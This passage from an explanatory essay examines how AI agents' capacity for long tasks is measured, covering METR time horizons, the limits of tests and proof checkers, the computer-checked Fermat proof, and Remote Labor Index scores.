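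An earlier METR comparison used much larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines. However, it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code instead of the projects' maintainers.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

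Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can fail other valid solutions. METR found little sign of this, as the tests had rejected an acceptable solution to only one of 27 problems it checked. More often, a flawed change passed because the tests didn't cover what was wrong with it.

### How long a task agents can finish

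METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators estimate how long an expert needs for each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve can be written as

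P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If failures occurred at a constant rate, this increase would mean that the chance of completing an hour's worth of work had risen from 50% to 97.5%.

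Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a January update, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take.

The choice of curve also matters, especially for readers who want an agent to succeed more than half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance of completing 6.75-hour tasks if b = 1, but only 2.7-hour tasks if b = 0.6. In an analysis of its earlier results, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons.

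A task that takes a person 27 hours may not involve 27 hours of dependent steps, since the person might spend the first ten learning a programming library that the model already knows. But if the final check covers the whole result, an agent still has to make the parts work together to finish the task.

### Failures that have little to do with length

Agents do less well on everyday work inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

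Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons therefore give a badly misleading picture of real work. Naam compares horizons at 80% success and gets 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The ratio is rough because the 26.7 hours is itself estimated from an index of other benchmarks.

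The 12 minutes is surprisingly short, given the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If the agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks and fail at a constant rate as they work, they should complete 80% of 52-minute tasks. But if 15% of all the tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request lacks essential information, the same 46% would imply 80% success only on tasks of about 18 minutes. An 80% success rate allows 20% of tasks to fail, and the impossible tasks would account for 15 of those 20 percentage points.

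The two OpenAI figures may not cover the same tasks and models. Naam also discusses impossible tasks as an objection. The calculation shows that a very short 80% horizon can come from failures unrelated to task length. Employers have good reason to care about such failures, but they are weak evidence that an agent loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

### Why a proof checker is an unusual judge

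Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor repaired a gap in it the following year. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

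A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or results already proved. It isn't swayed by plausible writing. Consider a familiar false proof that starts with two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero:

1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Most of the lines are correct, so someone reading quickly might miss the mistake. The step from line 3 to line 4 divides by a − b, which is zero. A proof checker would reject the argument because it lacks a proof that a − b is not zero, even if these lines appeared in the middle of a million correct ones.

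The checker examines one step at a time, like the program that checked the joins between passages A and B and accepted all sixteen pieces. It can still verify the whole proof because a formal proof states every distant relation it uses and has to end with the theorem that the agents set out to prove. If a step depends on a result from 10,000 lines earlier, it has to cite that result, and the checker confirms that the two fit exactly. The final chords of a sonata movement contain no such reference to its opening key.

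A proof checker is especially useful when many agents work on one project. If one agent proves a result for even numbers and another uses it for all numbers, the checker rejects the second agent's step. A reviewer who saw only one agent's work might miss the error.

A checker also changes how errors add up. If a proof has 100,000 steps and agents get each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that a first draft contains no errors is about 4 in 10^44. But the checker shows the agents where a step fails, and they can keep trying until it passes. The proof of Fermat's theorem therefore shows that agents can complete a huge, tightly connected project when they get exact feedback, not that they can work for days without errors.

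A checker can reject a bad step, but it doesn't organize the agents' work by proposing intermediate results or assigning their proofs. However, the agents did not have to discover the theorem's proof, since mathematicians had published one three decades earlier.

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly added the condition that a, b and c are all equal, the theorem would be trivial, because 2a^n can't equal a^n when a is positive. The checker would still accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. It also doesn't check whether the proof is clear or repetitive, so people have to judge that, as maintainers do with code that passes its tests.

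### Work that no program can check

Most long tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. No program can establish that a novel is satisfying or that a research plan is wise. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Correct answers in these fields are easy to verify, so developers can reward them automatically in training. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have improved as fast.

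METR's latest evaluation included work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

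The Remote Labor Index gives stronger evidence of progress on tasks that have no mechanical checker. It assigns agents real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

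The rise is much too large to be explained by better surface polish alone, and it suggests that agents can finish some long projects without a program correcting them. Most of the projects still fell short of a professional's standard. The score also doesn't separate organization from other qualities. An agent might fail because its drawings are ugly, or pass because an evaluator overlooks a conflict between two parts of the work.

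Researchers could test whether evaluators notice when the parts of a long task don't fit together, as they could test listeners with a scrambled piece of music. If the task is to draw plans for a two-storey house, a researcher could take a professional's plans and move the upstairs opening so that the staircase no longer meets it. Each floor would still look sensible by itself. If evaluators accepted the altered plans, their approval of an agent's plans would be weak evidence that the floors fit together.

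To credit agents with organizing a project, an evaluator also needs a record of what people decided and when they stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so some of the project's coherence comes from them, much as EMI's pieces took their overall plans from existing works and from Cope.
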